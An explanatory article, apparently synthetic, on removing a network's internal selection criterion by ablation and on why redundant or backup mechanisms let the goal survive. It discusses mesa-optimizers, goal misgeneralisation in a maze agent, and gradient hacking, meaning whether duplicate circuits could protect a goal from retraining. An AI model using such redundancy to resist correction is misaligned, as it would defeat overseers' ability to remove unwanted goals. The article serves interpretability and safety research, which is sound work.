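# Removing a neural network's selection criterion by ablation, and how redundant mechanisms limit the effect

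## What it means to remove a selection criterion by ablation

In neural network research, ablation means disabling one part of a trained network and observing how its behaviour changes. Researchers mostly use it to learn what the part does, much as neuroscientists learn from lesions. Ablation may also be a way to stop a network from competently pursuing an unwanted goal. If an internal mechanism scores the available options and favours those that serve the goal, disabling that mechanism should end the pursuit and leave the network's other abilities intact.

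A selection criterion is the internal standard by which a network scores options and picks among them, and so the part that makes its behaviour serve one goal rather than another. Whether real networks have such a part is an open question. Even if a network does, removing it may not have the intended effect.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a series of arithmetic operations that use fixed numbers, called weights, learned during training. Running the network on an input produces other numbers at each stage, called activations. Most ablations change the activations and leave the weights as they are.

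Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token (a word or a piece of one) has a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which passes up through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position by itself. Neither overwrites the vector. They add to it, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the rule for layer l as

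z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where a(l) is what the attention heads add and m(l) is what the MLP adds. This running sum, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. At the top of the stack the network converts the final sum into a logit, a raw score, for every possible next token. The additive design suits ablation well, because a researcher can work out what one head put into the sum and take it out again.

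A component is any part that a researcher can alter on its own, such as an attention head, a neuron, a channel in a network that processes images, a whole layer, or a single direction in the residual stream. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Components are convenient units to study, but they may not match how the network's computation is organised. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and single heads respond to several unrelated things and that some representations may spread over several layers. Ablating one head can therefore remove parts of several mechanisms while leaving part of the intended one in place.

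### Learned search and its criterion

The idea of a criterion inside a network comes from work on learned search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Because the definition concerns internal structure, behaviour alone cannot show whether a system meets it. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but runs no search itself; the person who designed it did the searching.

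Training is an optimizer because it searches possible weights for ones that do well on a training objective. If the resulting network also searches, it is a second optimizer, and its objective may differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the network's objective the mesa-objective and define it as "whatever criterion the mesa-optimizer is using to select between different possible outputs". The term "selection criterion" is slightly broader and covers any internal scoring of options, even if the network scores only a handful and does nothing as elaborate as a tree search.

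One of their examples distinguishes the criterion from general skill and from the candidates it scores. An agent learns to walk through mazes to a door, and in training every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn exactly the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may walk straight to a red object. It can still find a path as well as before, and this general skill would serve either goal. The candidates are the possible destinations and the routes to them. The criterion is whatever ranks red things above doors. Removing one red object, or the agent's internal representation of it, removes a candidate, and the agent will head for the next red object. Removing the path-finding leaves an agent that bumps into walls. Only removing the ranking should leave an agent that walks well but favours no destination.

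Why would training produce search in the first place? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Let P be the total amount of selection that training can apply, measured in bits (one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities), and let the network face N situations that each call for a different policy. Let x be the selection that the network performs for itself when it runs, and f(x) the price in training of a network that can do so. What remains of training, P − f(x), has to be spread over all N situations, whereas the network can direct the whole of x at the one in front of it. Each situation therefore receives

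(P − f(x))/N + x.

If f is smooth and rises ever more steeply, the maximum lies where f′(x) = N. With ten situations, one more bit of search is worthwhile as long as it uses up fewer than ten bits of training's selection. With a million situations, it is worthwhile for nearly any number of bits it uses up. Varied environments therefore favour search, and narrow tasks favour heuristics, fixed rules of thumb that training has worked out in advance. Tic-tac-toe needs no search because a few rules give perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model rests on questionable simplifications. They thought that for many networks of 2019, training did most of the selecting and produced a bundle of well-tuned heuristics. That possibility matters for ablation because such a bundle may contain nothing that scores candidates.

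### The argument and its hidden premise

With these terms in place, the case for ablation is short:

1. The network picks what to do by scoring candidates and favouring the ones that score well.
2. An identifiable circuit does the scoring.
3. The network's competent pursuit of the goal depends on that circuit.
4. Ablation removes the circuit's contribution.
5. Therefore, after ablation, the pursuit stops.

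The conclusion follows under only one of two readings of "depends on". If the phrase means that the network would not pursue the goal without the circuit, the argument is valid, but premise 3 assumes what the ablation is supposed to test. If it means only that the intact network uses the circuit when it pursues the goal, the conclusion does not follow. This second claim is the natural one to start from, and a researcher can check it on the intact network. But the argument then also needs the premise, which people tend to leave unstated, that nothing else in the network does the same work or starts to do it once the circuit is gone.

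Ablating a component may not remove the behaviour it supports. The network may have redundancy, meaning that more than one mechanism can do the same work. If either of two copies suffices, removing one changes nothing. Or the network may have a backup, a component that contributes little in the intact network but much more after another is ablated. When later components change what they contribute and so restore part of the behaviour, this is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conclude that a weak response to ablation is poor evidence that a component is unimportant.

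Premise 4, that ablation removes the circuit's contribution, depends on what the researcher puts in the circuit's place.

### The choice of a replacement value

A researcher who ablates a component has to replace its output, because later layers still require a vector of the same size. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation with its output on another input chosen at random. None of these replacements carries information about the current input, but they can give very different results.

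Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe two ways that replacing a component's value can hurt a network. Deletion removes information that later components were using. Spoofing inserts false information, so later components treat the input as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training and produce nonsense. Measuring what a component contributes requires the effect of deletion, and spoofing distorts that measurement. For example, suppose a component of the maze agent encodes the goal's position. Resample ablation replaces that position with the goal's position in some other maze, and the agent may go to an empty corner. It would seem to be pursuing a new goal when it was still pursuing the old one, using the wrong position.

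Their remedy, optimal ablation, is to supply the constant a* that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[ L( M(x with A set to a), M(x) ) ].

A is the component, M(x) is the intact network's output on input x, L measures how far the ablated output strays from it, and E averages over inputs. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent. No other replacement that ignores the input can have a lower loss, because a random replacement's loss is an average of the losses for constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. Any extra damage under zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing. Li and Janson measured every attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on a task where the model has to name the person who receives an object. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss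 under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resample ablation and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, so most of the damage under those three methods came from spoofing.

Optimal ablation is the most cautious test of whether a component matters, but it can miss a selection criterion that stays the same on every input. If a component always supplies the same signal, such as "red things are good", then the signal's mean and any random sample of it equal the original. The optimal replacement does too, because leaving the signal alone does no harm. All three methods would therefore preserve the criterion, and the researcher would record no effect. Scores that vary between candidates don't have this problem, because averaging removes the differences. But a network might well represent an unchanging goal as a constant, and removing it requires zero ablation or directional ablation.

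Directional ablation works on the residual stream rather than on a head or a neuron. The researcher first finds a direction that seems to carry the property of interest, often by fitting a linear probe, a simple predictor that reads the property off the activations. Let v be a vector of length 1 along that direction and h an activation vector. The ablated activation is

h′ = h − v(v·h),

where v·h, the dot product, measures how much of h lies along v. With h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2, so the formula subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The new vector has a dot product of zero with v, and everything at right angles to v has survived. *From Directions to Cones*, a study of how language models represent facts, *From Directions to Cones* (2025), applies the formula at every layer and every token position. A single application would leave later layers free to write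 the same signal back into the stream.

Removing another direction for comparison can show whether an ablation's effect is specific to the direction chosen. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) identified a direction in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, that separated two ways of responding to a request. Ablating it cut the behaviour's natural rate by more than half, while ablating a random direction of equal size changed nothing. The effect was therefore specific to that direction, but a good part of the behaviour remained.

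Some methods called ablation do more than remove a signal. *Value Entanglement* (2026) looks for directions in language models that represent different kinds of good, including moral good. Ordinary directional ablation gave no reliable results in its validation tests, so the study doubled the subtraction, to h − 2v(v·h). In the small example above, that turns a dot product of 2 into −2. This consistently disrupted the models' ratings, but it replaces the signal with its opposite, which is closer to spoofing than to deletion. A criterion that responds only to reversal therefore does not pass the argument's test, which requires a response to removal.

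### Direct and total effect

Because of self-repair, researchers need to distinguish a component's total effect from its direct effect. The total effect is how much the output changes when a researcher ablates the component and lets all later components respond. The direct effect is what the component itself adds to the output, with everything later held fixed. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "two" into "three", describes how to measure both. To measure the total effect, researchers replace the head's output where it arises and run the rest of the network. To measure the direct effect, they subtract the head's output from the residual stream and add the replacement only after all later components have run, so those components can't respond to the change.

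A toy case from McGrath and colleagues shows how much the direct and total effects of an ablation can differ. The output is y = x + f, where x is a component whose normal value is u, and f is a later component that gives 0 when x = u and gives u otherwise. The intact output is therefore u. If x is set to zero while f is held at its normal value of 0, the output falls to 0, so the direct effect is −u. If f can change, it supplies the missing u and the output stays the same, so the total effect is zero. Someone who ran only the ablation would conclude that x does nothing, although x produces the whole output in the intact network.

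The total effect matters most to anyone who wants the pursuit to stop, because the later components of a deployed network are free to respond to the ablation. The direct effect can help explain a disappointing result, but it is less informative for some components than for others. McGrath and colleagues note that components at the end of a circuit tend to have high direct effects, while those inside it work mainly through other components. A selection criterion is probably well inside the circuit, since it passes scores to whatever makes the choice and may add almost nothing to the output itself. A small direct effect is therefore weak evidence about whether the criterion matters, and it is better to measure how the scores change the next stage.

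### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a researcher ablates a circuit that seems to hold the criterion. If the argument is right, the network will still act fluently but will no longer favour the goal. In the maze, the agent will avoid walls and follow corridors, but it could end up anywhere. To confirm that the ablation removed the criterion and left the skill, the researcher can test the network on tasks that need the skill but involve no choice, such as walking down a corridor with a single exit. A stronger check is to give the agent a target in some other way. If it then goes there efficiently, it still had the skill but had lacked a target.

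The network might instead competently pursue a different goal. A weaker criterion may have been present all along and now determines the goal, or the replacement value may have spoofed a goal, as in the case of the wrong address. Repeating the ablation with several replacement values distinguishes the two, because the new goal changes with the replacement value only if it was spoofed. The candidate goals must also lead to different behavior in the test environment, as they do with blue doors and red objects, or the change of goal will go unnoticed.

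An ablation is hardest to interpret when it doesn't change the network's behavior. The researcher may have picked the wrong circuit, or the circuit may be right but have a duplicate or a backup. The method may also have restored the criterion, as mean ablation does when the criterion is a constant signal, because the signal's mean is the signal itself. Checking the activations just after the ablated circuit will show whether anything changed there. If it did, the next step is joint ablation, which ablates several components at once and so reveals work that any one of them can do alone.

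General damage is the outcome most easily mistaken for success, because a network that can no longer do anything also no longer pursues its goal. The standard controls are to ablate an equally large part of the network elsewhere and to test the network on unrelated tasks. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) used both in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They looked for neurons in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that predict whether the model's answer will be correct, and set the top 1% of them in one layer to zero. Doing this in layer 2 reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to 37.0%, whereas accuracy was 77.0% after zeroing the same number of random neurons. Scores on two tests of factual recall changed little, one rising by 3.6 points and the other falling by 3.0.

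These controls are good, but they leave the question open. The recall comparison comes from layer 2. After the same procedure in layer 5, the model solved 1.2% of the mathematics problems, which looks more like an inability to reason than the loss of a standard for judging its reasoning. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have very large activations, a possible confound. A stricter control would zero random neurons with equally large activations.

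### Replacing the goal, and the dispute over whether there is one to replace

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth argues that if researchers could find the criterion, they should change it rather than remove it, an approach he calls "Just Retarget the Search". He assumes that a capable AI system contains a search process that accepts a goal as an input, and that the system's internal concepts match human ones well enough to express the goal people want. Researchers would find the concept for that goal and the search process, then connect the concept to the search's goal input. He thinks this would eliminate the problem of an inner objective that differs from the training objective. Researchers would still have to choose the right target, and he does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

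Ablating a goal requires less knowledge than replacing it, because researchers don't have to locate a concept for the new goal or write it in a form that the search can use. But ablation does not determine what the network will do afterwards, and a network without a goal may be of little use. The main weaknesses of both methods are that researchers must be able to find the criterion, and that a second copy of the old goal will keep influencing the network after they rewrite or ablate the first.

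The strongest objection in the discussion below the essay is that there may be no criterion to find. One commenter noted that a model limited to 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, and most of the work would be in generating those ten. This is a serious problem for ablation, because if the process that proposes candidates already favours plans that serve the goal, removing the final scoring leaves a network that picks at random among ten plans that all serve it. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics useful only for winning. If it were told to keep as many pawns as possible instead, most of its machinery would be useless, because the goal of winning is built into the whole system.

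Wentworth answers that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps find a path between any two points in a maze. General methods can also produce new heuristics on demand, for instance by solving the problem with some constraints removed. He adds that people take on new and quite arbitrary tasks all the time, so something in them must accept a goal as an input. Search also calls itself on smaller problems, which requires it to accept different goals. The first commenter accepts that a trained network could have this design, with a single outermost goal to rewrite, but still expects real systems to rely more on specialised heuristics, with search in a minor role.

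The reply does establish that a separable criterion is possible, but no more. *Searching for Search*, an essay on how to recognise such a process inside a network, acknowledges that researchers do not have a clear idea of what "search" is beyond the textbook examples. Ablation requires less than Wentworth's design, though, which has a slot into which any goal can be written. It needs only a part whose loss makes the network stop favouring a particular goal. A network made largely of heuristics could have such a part if many of the heuristics read from one shared signal.

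Some recent evidence points to shared signals of that kind. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, and used the choices to estimate each task's utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it. A linear probe on the residual stream predicted these utilities for tasks outside its training set, and pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed which tasks the models chose. This looks much like scoring. But adding to a direction is a different experiment from removing it, and a signal can sway a choice without being the only thing that decides it. Even very simple choices have not yet been fully explained. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studies why a language model favours one number when the prompt asks for any number between 1 and 30. Its methods find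 neurons that shift the choice, but it lists finding a minimal circuit for making that choice as an open problem.

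## Why one ablation fails when two mechanisms do the same work

An invented example shows how an ablation can fail when a second mechanism is able to do the criterion's work.

Suppose a network picks option A over option B whenever its margin, the score of A minus the score of B, is above zero. Its selection criterion adds 2 to the margin. An unrelated slight bias toward the last option listed, here B, subtracts 0.5. The margin is 1.5, so the network picks A. Without the criterion, only the bias would remain, so the margin would be −0.5 and the network would pick B. Every ablation in this example is a zero ablation, and its effect is the amount by which it lowers the margin.

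### Three ways to build the same criterion

Two components can supply the criterion's 2 points in several ways. In an additive arrangement, each of two copies adds 1 point. Ablating one copy lowers A's margin over B to 0.5, so the network still picks A. Ablating both lowers the margin to −0.5, so the network picks B.

When either copy is enough on its own, each outputs 2 and a later component passes on the larger value. If a researcher ablates either copy alone, its output drops to 0, but the larger value is still 2, so the margin stays at 1.5. Ablating both copies removes the full 2 points.

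In a backup arrangement, the main copy outputs 2 and the backup outputs 0 while the main copy works. When the main copy is ablated, the backup outputs 1.6, and the margin falls from 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 to 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, so the main copy's total effect is 0.4. Its direct effect, measured with the backup held at 0, is 2. Ablating the backup alone changes nothing, because it already outputs 0. Some attention heads in GPT-2 small behave much like this backup, and larger language models show similar self-repair.

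The three networks make the same choice before any ablation, and they still make it after any single one.

### The interaction between two components

What the single ablations miss can be put into one number. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, define the interaction between two components as the effect of ablating both, minus the two single effects:

interaction = E(1 and 2) − E(1) − E(2).

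| Arrangement | Ablate component 1 | Ablate component 2 | Ablate both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Backup (component 1 is the main copy) | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |

A positive interaction is the part of the joint effect that the single ablations missed. The interaction can also be negative. Suppose the criterion needs one part to recognise the options and another to rank them, and contributes nothing unless both work. Ablating either part then removes all 2 points, ablating both removes the same 2, and the interaction is 2 − 4 = −2. This is the best case for anyone who wants to stop the pursuit, because ablating either part is enough.

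The zero in the additive row holds only if the researcher records the margin. A researcher who records only the network's choice sees no change from either single ablation and a flip from the joint one, as in the other two arrangements. A cutoff can also hide additive copies. Suppose ten copies add 0.2 each. Ablating any one of them lowers the margin from 1.5 to 1.3, so a researcher who ignores effects below 0.25 would discard all ten, although together they are the whole criterion. The choice flips only after eight are ablated. Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that studies of circuits often apply an arbitrary cutoff of this kind, which turns graded effects into a yes-or-no judgment on each component.

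### What a null result leaves open

If the backup arrangement also includes an irrelevant component, one that outputs 0 on every input and after every ablation, a researcher cannot tell it from the backup in the intact network. Both output 0, and ablating either changes nothing. If both write to the margin in the same way, the same small change to either output also has the same effect on the margin. Gong and colleagues prove that such pairs can exist. For such a pair, any score that depends only on a component's activation, its derivative and its single-ablation effect in the intact network must give both components the same value.

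The backup and the irrelevant component differ only after the main copy is ablated. Ablating the backup then lowers the margin by 1.6, while ablating the irrelevant component still has no effect. Gong and colleagues propose a method that relies on this difference. It measures each candidate component's effect with a chosen set of components present and again with that set ablated, then ranks the candidates by how much the size of the effect grows.

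A null result from one ablation therefore shows only that the network does not need the component on the inputs tested when the rest of the network is intact, not that the component is irrelevant.

Testing pairs is not always enough either. Suppose three copies each output 2 and a later component passes on the largest value. Ablating any one or two copies changes nothing, and every pair has an interaction of zero, so only ablating all three has an effect. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Gong and colleagues avoid testing every combination by removing a whole set at once and measuring how much a component's effect changes. That change equals the sum of the component's interactions, of every order, with members of the set. But the researcher has to choose the set. The main copy in the backup arrangement is a place to start because it has a large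 direct effect. When either copy suffices, ablating one alone has no effect, so single ablations don't show where to start.

### Overdetermined causes

A single ablation tests whether a network would have picked A without a particular component, such as an attention head. This way of identifying causes is much older than neural networks. In 1748 David Hume described a cause as something without which the effect would not have existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the modern version to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1973 defined one actual event as causally dependent on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. Courts in Britain and the United States use much the same "but-for" test when they ask whether the victim would have been harmed but for the defendant's action.

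The but-for test fails when an effect is overdetermined, meaning that it has several causes and each would have been enough. Mueller adapts an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. In this either-suffices arrangement, the bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so by the but-for test neither rock caused it to shatter.

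The backup arrangement corresponds to what philosophers call preemption. In a standard example, two assassins, A and B, take aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B holds his fire because he sees A pull the trigger. The death does not depend on A taking aim, because B would have fired instead, yet A killed the dictator. Lewis dealt with this by tracing a chain of events. The death depends on A's bullet in mid-flight, because B has already held back by then, and the bullet depends on A taking aim. Measuring a direct effect follows similar logic. When the backup is held at the inactive value it had in the intact network, the main copy contributes the full 2 points.

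No such chain exists for the two rocks, because Billy's rock is also on its way at every moment of Suzy's throw. Lewis thought symmetrical cases like this were poor tests of a theory, because people have no clear judgement about them.

Courts cannot set these cases aside so easily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American law departs from the but-for test here and holds both parties liable when two culpable acts were each sufficient for the harm. In a case of preemption, it holds liable only the party whose act took effect. These rules are a sensible way to assign responsibility, but preventing the harm requires stopping both parties. A court would convict only A of the killing, but a bodyguard who disarmed only A would not save the dictator, because B would then kill him. Likewise, a researcher who wants to end a network's pursuit of a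 goal has to disable the backup mechanism as well, even though it did nothing in the intact network.

### Evidence that networks contain such arrangements

Preemption is well documented, since Mueller counts backup heads and self-repair as examples of it. Simultaneous overdetermination had "not yet been attested in large language models" when Mueller wrote about it in 2024. Mueller also wrote that when several causes in a network produce the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each has some measurable effect of its own. If this is generally true, single ablations will find most copies of a criterion, provided the researcher records the margin and does not set the cutoff too high.

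*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of three logic gates. An OR gate works if any of its inputs is present, an AND gate needs all of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. Two mechanisms form an OR gate if either is enough on its own, and an ADDER gate if their effects add together.

Chen and colleagues compare two ways of testing a connection. Noising starts from a normal run and ablates parts of it. Denoising starts from a run on an altered input and restores the normal activations. In the either-suffices example, denoising would start with both copies off and the margin at −0.5. Restoring either copy alone would raise the margin to 1.5, so the test would detect each copy's full effect of 2. But denoising misses AND gates, because restoring only one of two necessary parts has no effect. Mueller likewise recommends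 both removing a signal where it is present and injecting it where it is absent.

Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they can find a circuit that fully reproduces a behaviour but whose removal doesn't stop it. A greedy search, for example, tests components one at a time and drops those that seem not to matter. In the either-suffices network, it ablates copy 1, nothing changes, and it leaves copy 1 out of the circuit. It then ablates copy 2 as well, the margin falls to −0.5, and it keeps copy 2. Had it started with copy 2, it would have kept copy 1. Researchers call either circuit faithful because it reproduces the network's choice by itself. Neither is complete, because removing it from the full network leaves the discarded copy in place, and the network still picks A.

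Chen and colleagues searched for these gates in GPT-2 small by both noising and denoising, using the task of naming the person who receives an object. They classed a connection as OR if only denoising found it, AND if only noising found it, and ADDER if both did. They then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the network's output changed. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing two AND connections had about the same effect as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections had a clearly larger effect than removing one. When they matched the components to their known roles in the task, the inputs to an OR gate almost always had the same role, as one would expect of interchangeable copies.

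When the searches on this task were repeated with 30 random seeds, the 1,000-connection circuits found by one noising method differed from each other by about 90 more connections, on average, than the circuits found by the same method with denoising added. This fits the idea that noising keeps an arbitrary member of each OR gate.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Removing one OR connection had a small effect partly because a connection got that label only if noising had failed to pick it out. The proportions of the three gates also depended on the search method. Greedy search found roughly equal numbers of each, while a method that learns which connections to keep found far more ADDER connections. The study makes it likely that a small language model has some either-suffices connections on a simple task, but it doesn't establish how common they are. A redundant connection is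 also very different from a duplicate selection criterion.

### Would copies protect a criterion from gradient descent?

If a second copy of a criterion can defeat an ablation, it might also protect the criterion from further training. This idea comes up in discussions of gradient hacking, the possibility that something inside a network influences how training changes the network. Networks learn by gradient descent, which computes the slope of the training error with respect to every weight, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Some researchers have proposed that duplication would block this, because if either copy is enough to produce the output, changing any single weight in one copy doesn't affect the output. The slope for that weight is then zero, so gradient descent doesn't change it.

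The essay *gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* considers a stricter version, with two identical submodules and a function that combines their outputs. If the outputs match, the function passes that value on. If they differ, it outputs zero or something random. This design would resist a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. A random change would almost never alter both copies in the same way, so nearly every altered network would perform terribly and the algorithm would discard it. Gradient descent, however, changes both copies at once.

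A short proof explains why. Let f₁ and f₂ be the outputs of the copies and C(f₁, f₂) the combining function. Suppose that C is differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined slope in every direction, and that C(f, f) = f for every value f. Differentiating both sides with respect to f gives, wherever the outputs are equal,

∂C/∂f₁ + ∂C/∂f₂ = 1.

Two numbers that sum to 1 cannot both be zero, so a gradient reaches at least one copy. This assumes that the training error depends on the combined output. If the criterion already does what training rewards, training does not push it to change, whether or not a copy exists.

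Here is a combining function that punishes any mismatch heavily:

C = (f₁ + f₂)/2 − 10(f₁ − f₂)².

When both copies output 2, C is 2. The penalty and its slope are both zero there, so C has a slope of ½ with respect to each copy. If training favours a lower output, gradient descent can move both copies to 1.9, and C falls smoothly to 1.9 with no penalty. Ablating one copy while the other still outputs 2 gives C = 1 − 40 = −39. A slope describes the effect of very small changes from the current values, and gradient descent follows the slopes for all the weights at once. Ablation changes one copy by a large amount and leaves the other where it was. Slopes and ablation can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about how well protected a mechanism is.

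A defender of the proposal objected that the two pieces of logic need not be copies feeding a dedicated combining function. They might be parts of two different computations that the network needs, each able to make the network fail under some condition. The reply was that a differentiable function with zero slope in two directions also has zero slope in any combination of them. That is correct, but a large change to both pieces can still matter. Let a and b be the strengths of the two pieces, and let the damage they do be 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). At a = b = 1, the damage is total and both slopes are zero, yet removing both pieces would eliminate the damage. The proof does not cover this case because the condition C(f, f) = f fails. The protection is still fragile, because if b slips to 0.9, the slope for a becomes 0.1 and gradient descent can start to weaken a.

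Functions that are not differentiable are another exception. The either-suffices arrangement is one of them, because it outputs the larger of two values. Where the values are equal, raising one copy raises the output but lowering it does not, so no single slope exists. Training software assigns one by convention, and if the convention gave both copies zero, training would change neither. An exact tie is unlikely to last, though. With outputs of 2 and 1.9, the larger copy receives the whole gradient and the smaller one none. Training can lower the larger copy until it drops below 1.9, then lower the other, and continue alternating between them. A staircase function, which is flat except at its jumps, would block gradients more reliably, but it would also do so for a single copy.

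A silent backup differs again, because its output does not match the main copy's. Suppose it outputs k(2 − c), where c is the main copy's output and the weight k is 0.8. In the intact network c is 2, so the backup outputs 0 whatever k is, and k receives no gradient. After the main copy is ablated, c is 0 and the backup outputs 1.6, as before. The margin's slope with respect to c is 1 − k = 0.2, which is small but not zero, so training against the criterion can begin to lower c. As c falls, the backup's output rises above 0, k starts to receive a gradient, and training can reduce both c and k. By contrast, ablating the main copy sets c to 0 in one step and leaves k at 0.8.

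## A maze-solving agent with eleven channels for one goal

The evidence for duplicate mechanisms so far comes from connections in a small language model, which have little to do with goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a representation of a goal inside a trained agent and interfered with it. To their knowledge, nobody had located one before in a trained network that chooses actions.

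### An agent with two goals

The agent is a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer passes small filters over an image and produces a set of channels, each a grid of numbers showing where in the image a filter's pattern occurs. The network receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and outputs a probability for taking a step in each of four directions and for staying put.

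Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained the network by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to a reward more likely. The mouse earned 10 points for reaching the cheese, which was always in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right of the maze. During training, "go to the top right" was therefore nearly as good a rule as "go to the cheese". In new mazes the cheese could be anywhere, so the two rules could lead to different places.

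In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that its designers did not intend. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse with the cheese always in the corner itself. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and walked to the corner. They saw the same thing in CoinRun, a platform game. *CoinRun videos*, a collection of recordings, shows an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent still dodges the monsters but runs to the end without picking up the coin. An agent trained with the coin at varying positions within the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

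The mouse trained with the 5 by 5 region falls between these two cases, going to the cheese in some mazes and to the top right in others. Mini and colleagues studied its choices at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. In 5,239 mazes with such a square, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, and the straight-line and walking distances from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was short.

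The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because only walking distance determines how soon the mouse gets its reward. Mini and colleagues take this effect as a sign that seeing cheese nearby activates the cheese goal, and they describe the agent as having several goals whose strength depends on context. Even saying that the agent has two goals is a simplification, because in some mazes the mouse goes to neither place.

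### Finding the channels

Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, for a total of 32,768 activations. They moved the cheese and compared the grids by eye. In 11 of the 128 channels, the high values moved with the cheese. Channel 55 was one of the clearest, with positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere.

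A channel can track the cheese without affecting what the mouse does, so the researchers tested the eleven by resampling, which means copying their activations from a second maze into a run on the first. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, copying from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, even if the walls differ. Copying from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should send the mouse to the wrong place.

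Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The higher rate with a different location shows that the network uses the location. Since the action sometimes changed even when the location was the same, the channels must also carry something else that affects behaviour. It is less clear why the action stayed the same in 60% of cases when the location differed. The false location may have been in the same direction as the real one, the mouse may have been heading for the corner anyway, or other channels may still have carried the real location.

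A second test gave weaker support. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Resampled channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location matters only in the first row, as expected. But most of the first row's effect appears even when the location is right, which should not happen if the channels contributed only location. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts. They suggest that they may have picked channels with unusually large effects of every kind, and that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones.

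Resampling supplies a false location, so it cannot show whether the mouse needs these channels to pursue cheese. Zeroing them is a more direct test. When Grietzer zeroed only channel 55, the mouse's attraction to the cheese weakened slightly but reliably, and its behaviour did not otherwise change.

### Redirecting the mouse

Adding a signal to channel 55 had a much larger effect than removing one. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in the channel to +5.5, about nine times the value that real cheese produces there, and the mouse often walked to the corresponding place in the maze. To measure how well this worked, they took the cheese out of the maze, chose a target square, and calculated

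P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of each correct step on the shortest path to the target. P is therefore a typical probability per step, which makes long and short paths comparable. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels.

The difference compounds over successive steps. The chance of walking ten steps without a mistake or a pause is 1.3% at 0.647 per step and 2.6% at 0.695.

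Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits outside the eleven channels. Part of the gap could also arise because a single artificial value only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces. Still, editing more channels helped even though each edit was less than a fifth as large, as one would expect if the signal is spread over many channels and some have not yet been identified.

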